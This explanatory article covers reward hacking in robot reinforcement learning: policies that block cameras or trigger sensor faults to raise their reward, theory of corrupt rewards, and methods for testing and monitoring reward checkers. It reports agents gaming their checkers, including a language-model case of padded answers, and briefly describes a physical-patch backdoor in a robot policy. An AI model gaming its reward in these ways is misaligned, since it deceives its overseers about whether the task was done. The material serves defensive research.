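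Training can also teach a policy to avoid bad readings. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) trained a walking policy in simulation together with a network that estimated the robot's speed. The researchers suggest that the policy learned to avoid states in which the estimate was unreliable. This is probably because the policy used the estimate as an input while the simulator could supply the true speed for the reward, so a bad estimate made the robot walk worse and earn less reward. If the reward is calculated from the estimate instead, the policy earns more when its speed is overestimated.

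### The grasping hand of 2017

The best-known case of a blocked view comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on that model's score.

In one task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. They saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and in a flat image an object behind the hand can look much like one inside it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which solved this particular problem.

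According to OpenAI's post, the robotics tests were simulated, but retellings can make the case sound more physical than it was. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, and the paper's abstract refers to "physical manipulation tasks". The case is good evidence that this can happen, but OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the trick appeared, so we can't tell from it how common the behaviour is.

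### How many hardware cases hold up

Several cases on real equipment look similar at first, but most lack one of the necessary parts:

| Case | What happened | Does it show reinforcement learning exploiting a physical sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio, 2002 | A circuit scored well by amplifying nearby radio signals | No, the method was evolutionary search |
| Diving quadruped, 2022 | A robot pitched onto its head for a brief burst of forward speed | No, the reward formula was wrong |
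| Chiller set to 47°F, 2022 | A policy raised a setting until another thermometer read 45°F | Unknown, because nobody established which thermometer was right |
| Bowl task, 2026 | A reward model accepted 45 failed attempts during training on a real arm | Partly, because the model misread the camera images |
| Wrong drawer, 2026 | A real arm opened the wrong drawer more often after training | No, the policy had trained in simulation |

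None of the five cases shows a policy learning on hardware to block or alter a sensor. The bowl task comes closest. Luo and colleagues describe its false positives as reinforcing incorrect behaviour, but the count of 45 doesn't show whether the wrong attempts became more frequent, and the success rate rose in the same run.

The evolved radio is a well-documented physical example of a measurement loophole. Bird and Layzell wanted an algorithm to build a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25 kHz without capacitors, which normally set the frequency. To make it easier for the search to get started, their scoring rule rewarded any output signal, even noise. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Those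 signals were steady enough over the 2-millisecond measuring window to pass the test. A longer window might have exposed the problem, which could not have occurred in a simulation without the laboratory's radio waves.

Singh and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues in *SERL*, warn that a policy can fool a fixed classifier, but neither warning describes an observed case. Unpublished cases may well exist. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers mostly share such stories informally, and 16 of their 26 accounts are new recollections from the people involved. A story about a robot that covered its own camera is still an anecdote unless somebody recorded the reward, the true outcome and how both changed during training.

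### A formal model of corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues model the problem with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. It has states, actions and probabilities for moving between states, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It also includes the true reward ṙ, the observed reward r̂ and the function C_s that maps the first to the second, here called the corruption function. The house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C_s(ṙ) = 1 there, whatever the true reward is. Where the sensor works, C_s(ṙ) = ṙ. The learning algorithm receives r̂ but not C_s.

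No policy can guarantee good results without some assumption about the errors, a result known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*. The proof pairs each possible world with one that has identical readings but the opposite true rewards, 1 − ṙ, so a policy behaves the same way in both.

Suppose the house robot has 100 time steps to divide between standing in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, and baking cakes, where it reads 0. In one world the readings are correct, and in the other showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1. A robot that showers for 70 steps and bakes for 30 earns 70 in the first world and 30 in the second. It could have earned 100 in either, so it loses 30 in the first and 70 in the second.

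The two losses add up to 100 however the robot divides its time, so at least one of them is 50 or more. The general proof works in the same way. Over t steps, a policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. Let M be the highest total that any policy could earn in the first world and m the lowest. The highest possible total in the second world is then t − m. If a policy earns G in the first world, it earns t − G in the second, and its losses are

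(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m

M − m is also the largest loss any policy could suffer in the first world, so every policy risks at least half that loss in one of the two worlds.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Everitt and colleagues make the problem more tractable by limiting the errors. They assume that engineers have made certain states safe, meaning that the readings there are known to be correct, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. A robot's safe state might be its home position in a laboratory where somebody has checked the sensors. They do not assume that every error is small, because the error in the shower example is large.

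These limits aren't enough on their own. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with many good states, no traps and at most a few wrong readings, and ordinary reinforcement learning still does about as badly as possible. With 100 unsafe states, the long-run loss can reach 99% of the available reward. An agent that treats the reading only as evidence of the true reward can do equally badly. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a corrupt state's high reading.

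*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) adds the assumption that similar states have similar true rewards. A drawer that is 21 mm open should earn nearly the same as one that is 20 mm open, so an isolated jump in the reading is suspicious. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the algorithm finds pairs whose readings differ by more than that distance allows. It marks the readings that violate this limit most as corrupt, until all the remaining readings are within it. It then replaces each corrupt reading with the lowest value consistent with the uncorrupted readings of neighbouring states.

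The test used a 5 × 5 grid where the true reward rose from 6 to 10 towards a goal. In two corners, the true reward was 6 but the measured reward was 11. An ordinary algorithm went to a corner and earned a true total of 48, while the new method earned the maximum of 64. The new method needed about 57,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 for an algorithm that received the true reward. The extra episodes are quick to run in a small simulation but would take much longer on a robot.

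This method would miss a gradual error. If an arm slides slowly in front of the camera and the score rises by 0.02 in each frame, no two consecutive readings differ by much.

### Decoupled feedback

With *decoupled feedback*, an agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the house robot might leave the shower and ask a person in the kitchen whether showering was useful, so that the answer doesn't depend on a wet sensor.

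Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can judge each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of those judgments that can be wrong. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because fewer than half the judgments can be wrong. Three judgments are enough if one may be wrong, and five if two may be. The proof also requires a finite number of states, all of which the agent can reach.

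For the drawer, the closest equivalent is to take another image after the arm has moved out of the way and replace the earlier score with one based on that image. This takes a few seconds per attempt and works only if the drawer stays where the robot left it.

The proof assumes that errors come from where the robot is when it judges, rather than from what it judges. If a dark panel looks like an open drawer from every angle, the robot will repeat the mistake from each new viewpoint. Tampering is harder to handle, because a camera that the arm has knocked still gives wrong readings after the arm returns to its home position. Everitt and colleagues leave open the cases where the agent's actions change the corruption function and where the agent receives wrong information about its state. Both occur when a robot alters a camera that it uses for control and reward.

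### Quantilisation

When a task offers no second viewpoint, *quantilisation* reduces the damage from corrupted readings by choosing at random among good options instead of always taking the one with the highest reading. In Everitt and colleagues' simple version, the agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and one of them is corrupt. If at least 32 states have readings of 0.968 or more, the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%. The expected true reward is then at least 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. An agent that always took the highest reading could end up in the corrupt state and earn nothing. In general, with q corrupt states out of N and the best threshold, the average loss per step is at most

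1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

This bound needs plenty of good states. In a test on a 25-tile grid, one corrupt tile read 1 but was worth 0, and each good tile was worth 0.9. The researchers compared a quantilising agent with Q-learning over 100 runs:

| Good tiles | Q-learning, observed reward | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilising agent (δ = 0.2), true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
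| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The quantilising agent's results varied widely between runs, as one would expect when it settles on a randomly chosen tile. With one good tile, raising the threshold to 0.8 cut the agent's average true reward to 0.05.

A robot can't usually stay in one state and keep earning reward, so it would have to choose among whole policies. But a hundred policies may all earn their reward from the same corrupt state, so the general version of the method chooses among policies that draw reward from different states. Everitt and colleagues say this version is unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy first. Random choice also wouldn't help much where the error is common. In the CriticHack drawer experiment, for example, wrong-drawer failures were almost as common as successes from the start and scored nearly as high.

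### A simulated fault triggered by hard landings

*Modification-considering value learning*, or MCVL, checks new experience before the policy learns from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested it on seven simulated tasks. It starts with data that contain no reward hacking, from which a reward model learns what rewards to expect. When a new reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the algorithm goes through these steps:

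1. It makes two copies of the current policy and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies in a model of the environment and scores them with the current reward model and value estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the new experience if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new attempt.

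If the score is always within ε of the true return, this rule rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε.

Three of the tasks used simulated robots with deliberate faults:

| Robot | What triggered the false reward | Size of the false reward | Training time compared with the standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, with four legs | Contact force above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force | 3.0 times |
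| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | High speed with the front of the body close to the ground | 1 for each millimetre below a reference height | 4.2 times |
| Reacher, an arm | Keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps | 50, once | 1.8 times |

The Ant fault represents an inertial unit that saturates when a robot lands hard and then overstates the robot's speed. Over ten runs, MCVL performed about as well as an algorithm trained on the true reward. The standard algorithm did worse because it learned to make hard contacts instead of learning a stable gait.

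A simpler method did nearly as well on this task. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training on random movements and used its predictions as the reward. On average, this matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including Ant. But in one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and the policy's true performance collapsed. The Ant results therefore support ignoring implausible rewards more than they support MCVL's elaborate check.

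A real robot would face several difficulties that the simulation left out:

- **Scoring.** For the Ant test, the two copies ran in the exact simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its own movements, which the researchers tried only in a simple grid task.
- **Size of the fault.** The false reward on Ant was at least 4,000 in a single step, when ordinary rewards are a few points. A slipping foot that added 0.2 to the speed reading would fall below the check's threshold of 2 and pass unexamined.
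- **Other readings.** The fault changed only the reward. A saturated inertial unit would also give the policy a wrong speed to act on.
- **Resets.** The simulator could start again instantly after each rejection, while a physical robot needs somebody or something to put it back.

Another of the seven tasks resembles a blocked camera: the agent waters tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when it had a model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition. The drawer task would require a model that tracks the drawer's true position, which is what the camera is meant to measure.

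### Protecting the measurement

No single protection covers all three kinds of influence:

| Protection | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Put sensors out of reach | Coarser images from a distant camera | The arm can still block the view |
| Add a second view | Another camera to buy and calibrate | One pose may fool both cameras |
| Compute the reward on a separate machine | Network delays and clocks to synchronise | A misleading image arrives unchanged |
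| Reject blocked or saturated readings | Lost data, and software to recognise the fault | A policy may benefit if rejected attempts don't count |
| Limit optimization | Smaller improvements in the real task | Common errors can grow from the start |

Mounting the camera on the ceiling and limiting the arm's range prevents most collisions between them, but if the image then covers 1 m of the scene instead of 25 cm, each of the 128 pixels across the image covers about 8 mm instead of 2 mm. A marker on the drawer has to stay within the arm's reach, because the gripper must touch the drawer. An encoder inside the cabinet would be harder to disturb, but each drawer would need its own. In a plant, engineers can let the policy write temperature settings without giving it access to calibration values or alarm limits.

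Two cameras help most when they look from different directions. Suppose each wrongly accepts 5% of failures and correctly accepts 95% of successes, with independent errors. Counting an attempt as a success only when both cameras accept it lets through 0.25% of failures and about 90% of successes. But if one arm position blocks both views, training can make that position common, and the 0.25% figure no longer applies.

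Calculating the reward on a separate machine protects it from software faults and from code that can alter files on the robot's computer. This matters little for a policy that can only send motor commands, but more for systems such as *ENPIRE*, where an AI agent runs the robot by calling software skills. The separate machine should read the cameras directly, or the robot's computer could still pass it altered images.

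When the software rejects a sensor reading, it needs a rule for scoring the attempt. Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and blocks the camera in 35 of its 70 failures. If the software discards the blocked attempts, the measured success rate rises to 30 out of 65, or 46%, and training discourages only the failures the camera recorded. Counting blocked attempts as failures removes the advantage of blocking the camera, but it also penalizes a robot that opens the drawer properly and happens to hide it. Moving the arm away and taking another picture is better where time allows. After an accelerometer saturates, the software should also reject speed estimates until another sensor has corrected them.

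Limiting optimisation means stopping training early or penalising large departures from the starting policy. This can keep a policy from finding rare ways to exploit the sensor, but nobody has established how much optimisation is safe for robots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of success checks for robot policies, calls the question of how far one can optimise against a learned check "largely undeveloped". A sensible limit also depends on the sensor, because a policy needs little training to exploit an error that it already triggers in one in seven attempts.

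People outside the project can interfere with sensor signals too. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports that a physical patch in view could trigger a chosen behaviour in a real wheeled robot whose training the researchers had compromised. The attack worked through the policy's observations, but a reward computed from the same camera could also be vulnerable. Controlling access to the equipment, authenticating sensor messages and checking important readings against an independent instrument all reduce the risk, although authentication can only confirm which camera sent an image, not whether someone has altered the scene.

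## Testing the measurement before and during training

Engineers can test a reward sensor before training, on attempts by the policy that will learn from it, and again as that policy changes. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose a way of judging outcomes that is more trustworthy than the reward sensor.
2. Run the starting policy and label every attempt that way.
3. Compare the labels with the observed rewards. Count false positives and false negatives separately, and for each kind of failure.
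4. Compare the counts with a pass mark chosen in advance, and repair the reward if it falls short.
5. Train.
6. At intervals, label a random sample of new attempts, plus the attempts with the highest rewards.

### Choosing a reference

The reference measurement can be slow and expensive because it is needed for only hundreds of attempts, rather than every attempt in training. For the drawer, a person with a ruler would do. For the chiller plant, a recently calibrated portable thermometer in the same water could work.

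A person who watches the video that the reward model scored will share some of its blind spots, so it is better to look at the drawer itself or use another camera angle. The person should also judge each attempt before seeing its score.

People also make mistakes when they label attempts. If two people label the same 50 attempts and disagree about three, their labels can't show whether a detector's error rate is 1% or 3%. *No Free Checker*, the 2026 survey of about 150 success checks for robots, notes that papers report the human error rate far less often than the agreement between human and machine.

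### How many labels are enough

If a detector wrongly accepts a fraction f of failures, the chance that it accepts none of n independent failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so after n failures with no false positives, the upper limit on f at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

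| Failed attempts labelled | False positives found | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

Published limits can be slightly wider when they split the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. With all 5% on the lower side, the limit is 86.1%.

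Only failed attempts help set an upper limit on a detector's false-positive rate, and each kind of failure must be counted separately. In the CriticHack drawer experiment, the starting policy made 512 attempts, but only 72 opened the wrong drawer. Even if a detector had rejected all 72, its error rate on wrong-drawer failures could still have been as high as 4%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 2,100 attempts, or 40% of the number in a whole training run.

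An operator could produce wrong-drawer failures faster by steering the arm to the wrong handle, but a detector may be more or less accurate on those recordings than on the policy's own. *No Free Checker* cites GE-Sim 2.0, a system whose checker was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a world model than on real recordings of the same tasks.

The rule also assumes that attempts are independent. If glare makes the closed drawer look open all afternoon, 50 attempts from that afternoon provide little more evidence than one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks that robots perform without resets, recommends counting whole runs, because each job starts in the state the previous one left. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects instead of attempts to show that a detector works on new objects.

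Engineers should also fix the number of labels in advance. If the true false-positive rate is 3%, a batch of 100 failures has a 5% chance of containing no false positives. If the team labels a new batch after each bad result, the chance that at least one of ten batches contains none is 39%. Teams that want to stop early need a method designed for it, such as a *confidence sequence*, a set of limits that stay valid however often the team checks the results.

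### Setting the pass mark

The right pass mark depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of real successes, and engineers want at least 90% of its rewards to go to real successes:

| Starting success rate | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | Failures to label, if none is a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | About 1,400 |
| 10% | 1.2% | About 250 |
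| 20% | 2.6% | About 110 |
| 50% | 10.6% | About 30 |

Using demonstrations to raise a 2% starting success rate also makes the detector much easier to test. The 90% target is a choice, and uniform errors above it would slow training but not necessarily misdirect it.

The test needs a separate condition for errors concentrated in one kind of failure. A reward should fail the test if any kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace, as wrong-drawer failures did when Luo and colleagues compared scores before training. A detector could meet the overall pass mark and still fail this condition if the failures it scored too high were rare at the start.

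### Why a training reward needs a stricter test

*No Free Checker* distinguishes four uses of a score:

| Use | Where the attempts come from | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | A fixed set, recorded without regard to the score | The policy imitates a failure |
| Ranking policies | Policies that did not learn from the score | The team deploys the wrong policy |
| Training reward | A policy that changes to raise the score | The policy satisfies the checker without doing the task |
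| Approving actions while the robot runs | A policy whose actions must pass the check | The hardware may break |

Suppose a detector mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, and in all of these the arm hides the drawer. If the detector is used to filter 1,000 recorded failures, it lets through ten bad examples, and that number doesn't grow. If it is used as a training reward, it rewards the policy for hiding the drawer, so the policy learns to do so more often. Average accuracy is therefore enough for selecting data, but a training reward must have no error that the policy can learn to trigger.

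The survey finds three ways of validating a checker:

- **Agreement with a fixed reference.** This is the cheapest test. A single agreement rate omits how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives, how uncertain the rate is, and what kind of attempts it covers.
- **The policy that results from training on the checker.** This measures what the designers care about, but every test costs a training run.
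- **Behaviour under a search for errors.** Here an algorithm or a policy looks for failures that the checker accepts. A checker that does well on ordinary recordings may do badly here.

The survey asks researchers to report nine metrics, six for scores that select data or policies and three more for scores that a policy optimises:

| Metric | What to report |
|---|---|
| Independent rollout count | The number of attempts behind each success rate |
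| Error rate by type | False positives and false negatives, with the number of labels for each |
| Rollout type | Whether a person, a script or the policy itself produced the attempts |
| Agreement with human labels | The agreement rate, and how well two people agree with each other |
| Calibration | Whether attempts that score about 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time |
| Transfer to another robot | The extra error on a robot absent from the checker's training data |
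| Proxy gain that transfers | The share of the rise in reward that independent checkers confirm |
| Error over training | The error on attempts by the first and the last version of the policy |
| False positives under search | Failures that a deliberate search gets the checker to accept |

To calculate how much of the proxy gain transfers, researchers score the first and last versions of a policy with the training checker and with a panel of checkers not used in training. If the average score rises by 0.14 on the training checker and by 0.07 on the panel, half the gain transfers.

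The panel's members must not all make the same mistakes. If none of them can tell the middle drawer from the upper one, they will confirm a gain that comes from opening the wrong drawer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language-model training, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. A drawer encoder would probably add more to such a panel than another vision-language model would.

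### How far a policy can optimise against a checker

Researchers have measured how a language model's true performance first rises and then falls as the model optimises an imperfect reward. *No Free Checker* found no comparable measurements for learned checkers in robotics, and no shared benchmark of how easily a policy can exploit each checker. Work published since then has partly filled these gaps.

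The CriticHack experiments compare trained policies' rewards with the true outcomes and show that the size of a reward gain can be uninformative about those outcomes. Training on Robometer raised Robometer's average score by 0.137, and training on a repaired version, which gave no credit for moving the wrong drawer, raised that same score by 0.127. Although the gains were similar, only training on the unrepaired reward made wrong-drawer failures much more common.

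Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, varied the amount of optimisation directly, without training their simulated robot any further. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed N possible movements, and a checker chose the one with the highest predicted reward. The checker predicted the results of each movement using a second simulator, to which the researchers had added errors. With a larger N, the checker compares more movements and is more likely to find high scores, including wrong ones.

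In one task, the robot had to put a frying pan in place, and the checker's predictions of object positions had random errors of about 10 cm. Increasing N from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task with this checker, but always did with an accurate one.

Results over all 60 test cases were milder. With N = 75, the robot completed 47.0% of tasks safely using the faulty checkers, compared with 49.8% using an accurate one and 43.8% with no selection. A harder search still helped on average, but it also led to more choices that the checker predicted were safe but that broke a safety rule. In one comparison, these rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Choosing randomly among high-scoring movements, favoring those with higher scores, recovered some of the loss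 when the checker's errors were in the robot's simulated motion.

The results for the worst individual tasks come from ten attempts per setting, and the researchers chose those tasks because they showed the effect strongly. The errors were also artificial. The study shows that optimising harder can hurt, but it doesn't show at what point this would happen with a particular camera or reward model on a real robot.

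Work on language models also provides evidence that a test before training can predict trouble. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One checker gave full marks to any list of facts that was enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant facts did not lower the score. Before training, the researchers compared this checker with an exact one on prepared answers. The first checker ranked the worse answer higher in 21% of pairs and scored answers too high on average.

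The researchers predicted that the model would pad its lists, and it did. The observed reward ended at 0.94, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87. The faulty checker did some damage in all ten replications, but the amount varied and the researchers could not explain why. This kind of test can therefore give a useful warning without showing how bad the result will be.

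### Why the result expires, and how to renew it

If a detector produces no false positives on 300 failed attempts, the resulting 1% upper limit on its false-positive rate applies only to failures like those 300. Training changes which failures the policy produces, so the overall false-positive rate can rise even if the rate for each kind of failure stays the same.

In the drawer experiment, training on Robometer raised the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer from 17% to 34%. If Robometer's success test kept accepting 89% of these wrong-drawer failures and 2% of other failures, its overall false-positive rate would have risen from about 17% to about 32%.

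A policy can also find a trick that the first test had little chance of catching. If the arm hides the drawer in one attempt in 1,000, a sample of 300 attempts will miss it 74% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They compared different models rather than following one through training, but a robot's failures may also become more convincing as it improves.

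*No Free Checker* makes the same point about statistical safety margins. Engineers often choose a margin that contains a checker's error on, say, 95% of test recordings. The guarantee holds for later recordings only if they come from the same mix of behaviour, and training changes that mix. Some methods keep readjusting the margin, but their guarantees hold only in the long run.

Engineers therefore have to keep labelling both a random sample of attempts and the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a trick appears in 20 of the latest 1,000 attempts and earns the highest scores. A random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it, but the 20 highest-scoring attempts will all use it. The overall false-positive rate still has to be estimated from the random sample, because the highest-scoring attempts were not chosen at random.

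A small sample gives only a loose limit on the detector's error rates. If 30 of the 50 random attempts are failures and the detector rejects them all, the false-positive rate could still be almost 10%. If engineers add the new labels to the detector's training data, they need fresh labels to test the updated version.

### Which sensors reveal a silent failure

Monitoring works better with a second sensor that can reveal the reward sensor's mistakes. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, compared joint data with camera images on two simulated tasks, in which a two-armed robot passed a cube from one arm to the other or put a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the objects' positions and friction made some attempts fail.

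A simple check on the robot's own motion data first decided which attempts looked successful. Bedi kept 500 of these for each task. The simulator's record of the objects showed that 238 of the cube attempts and 159 of the peg attempts had actually failed. Bedi then trained two detectors to find those failures. One used 39 statistics of the joints' speeds, and the other used the object's position and apparent size in the final image. On 150 attempts held back for testing, they did as follows:

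| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | Joint speeds | 97% | 97% |
| Passing the cube | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | Joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
| Inserting the peg | Camera | 94% | 99% |

The joint data worked well on the cube task because a misplaced or dropped cube changes the load on the arm. A badly seated peg affects the joint data less. Even the 65% is probably too high for a real robot. The scripted controller had access to the peg's position and used it to adjust the arm's path, so the joint speeds indirectly contained that position.

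Joint speeds also differed very little. During the first 100 steps of the cube task, a normalised measure of speed averaged 0.8598 in real successes and 0.8608 in false ones. The detector could use this difference of 0.001 only because the simulated sensors had no noise, so values within each group varied by only about the same amount. A cutoff halfway between the averages would sort about 69% of attempts correctly.

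On a real robot, sensor noise, friction and motor temperature also vary. If they spread the values by 0.01, the same cutoff would be right about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The difference over the next 100 steps was larger, about 0.007, and some of it might still be detectable on a robot with little such variation.

The camera results are probably optimistic too, since the detector found brightly coloured objects in clean simulated images. The study still suggests that if the reward comes from the arm's encoders, the independent sensor should observe the drawer itself.

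### Monitoring with independent measurements

The reward shouldn't use the second sensor's reading. If it does, the policy can learn to exploit that sensor's errors too, and the team loses its independent check. For the same reason, the policy shouldn't receive the reading as an input. Luo and colleagues also recommend monitoring training with outcome measurements that are independent of the reward.

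An independent measurement doesn't have to be continuous. If a robot walks in a straight line for 20 seconds and its filter estimates a speed of 0.5 m/s throughout, the robot should end up 10 m from where it started. If a tape measure shows 6 m, the feet were slipping.

In a chiller plant, engineers can use conservation of energy. The heat that a chiller sends to the cooling towers should equal the heat it takes from the building's water plus the electrical power of its compressor:

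heat rejected = heat removed + compressor power

In Singapore, the Building and Construction Authority requires this check in energy audits of water-cooled plants. Its *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling System* (2020) calls for readings every minute for at least a week, and the two sides must agree within 5% in more than 80% of the readings.

One set of readings in the code's worked example gives 2,079 kW of heat removed, 308 kW of compressor power and 2,496 kW of heat rejected. The first two add up to 4.4% less than the heat rejected, so the readings pass. If the supply thermometer then starts to read 1°F low, the calculated heat removed rises to 2,275 kW and the sum becomes 3.5% more than the heat rejected. The readings still pass, even though the error has raised the measured cooling load by almost 10%. Plotting the balance over time would show the jump from −4.4% to +3.5%.

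Some errors don't affect the balance. For example, if the supply and return thermometers both read 2°F low, the difference between them is still correct. BCA therefore also requires auditors to compare the permanent thermometers with a calibrated portable one, and the average difference may not exceed 0.07°C. The two thermometers in the chiller study disagreed by 2°F (1.1°C), about 16 times that limit.

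These audits may be three years apart, which is too long for a policy retrained every day. A team could run the balance check continuously and use the portable thermometer before training, after any recalibration and whenever the balance shifts.

### Calibration records and stored rewards

The template in BCA's *Energy Audit Report For Building Cooling System* (2020) lists each instrument's serial number, location, range, uncertainty, last calibration date and calibration laboratory. A reinforcement learning project can usefully add the readings before and after each adjustment, because the difference between them is the correction to apply to older data.

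Every stored reward should come with the raw sensor readings, which are needed to correct the reward later, as well as the version of the reward code and the calibration values. If the reward uses a learned detector, the record should also include the detector's model version, instruction and cutoff.

In the earlier example of a reward based on power per ton of cooling, a thermometer error of 1°F made a true 0.600 kW per ton read as 0.545. After recalibration, the same operation would read as 0.600. An algorithm that learns from both old and new data would treat the plant's earlier settings as about 10% more efficient than they were.

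To correct this, engineers can:

1. Find the period during which the thermometer was wrong.
2. Apply the correction to the raw readings from that period, keeping the originals.
3. Recalculate the rewards, limits and any policy inputs that used those readings.
4. Retrain the parts of the policy that learned from the old values.

If nobody knows when the error began, discarding the data from the uncertain period may be safer than guessing at a correction. Stored rewards that came from a learned model also need correcting when that model changes. *No Free Checker* describes PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns a reward model from human comparisons and recalculates all stored rewards whenever it updates that model.

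### Warning signs and when to stop

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failed training runs, lists six common causes of failure, none of which is the learning algorithm. It describes the reward as the one that people suspect least. Its sign of a bad reward is that the training reward rises while the task measure falls. On physical equipment, several other signs are worth watching:

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check first |
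|---|---|---|
| Observed reward rises, independent measure stays flat | The policy exploits an error | The highest-scoring attempts |
| Success rises along with one kind of failure | The reward pays for both | Average scores for each kind of outcome |
| Attempts suddenly get shorter | The detector reports success too early | Images taken after the arm moves away |
| More blocked, missing or saturated readings | The policy affects the sensor | Whether those attempts earn more reward |
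| Reward changes on one particular date | Recalibration or new reward code | The calibration and version records |
| Nearly every attempt gets the same reward | The detector accepts or rejects everything | A sample of labelled attempts |

The last sign can mean that learning has stopped. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a checker that scored only the final decision soon gave every answer full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

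It takes many trials to tell that a success rate has stopped improving. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. Measuring how far the drawer opened, rather than only whether it opened far enough, can reduce that number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a comparison that took 80 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, but 18 when each received a graded score.

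Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A team can use a stricter limit for each check, or treat the first alarm as a reason to label more attempts.

Reasonable rules, written down before training, would be:

- Stop immediately if the policy moves, covers or damages a sensor, or if an independent instrument shows that it has broken a safety limit.
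- Pause if several of the highest-scoring attempts use the same trick, even if the average success rate is still rising.
- Pause if a random sample shows that false positives exceed the pass mark, or that one kind of failure has grown by more than chance would explain.
- Pause if the observed reward has risen over two successive checks and the independent measure has not.
- End training when the independent measure levels off, even if the observed reward is still climbing.

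After a pause, the team can return to the last version of the policy that passed, correct the reward and recalculate the rewards in the stored data. The team then needs to test the corrected reward on new attempts by that version, because the labels from the starting policy cover behaviour that may no longer be typical.
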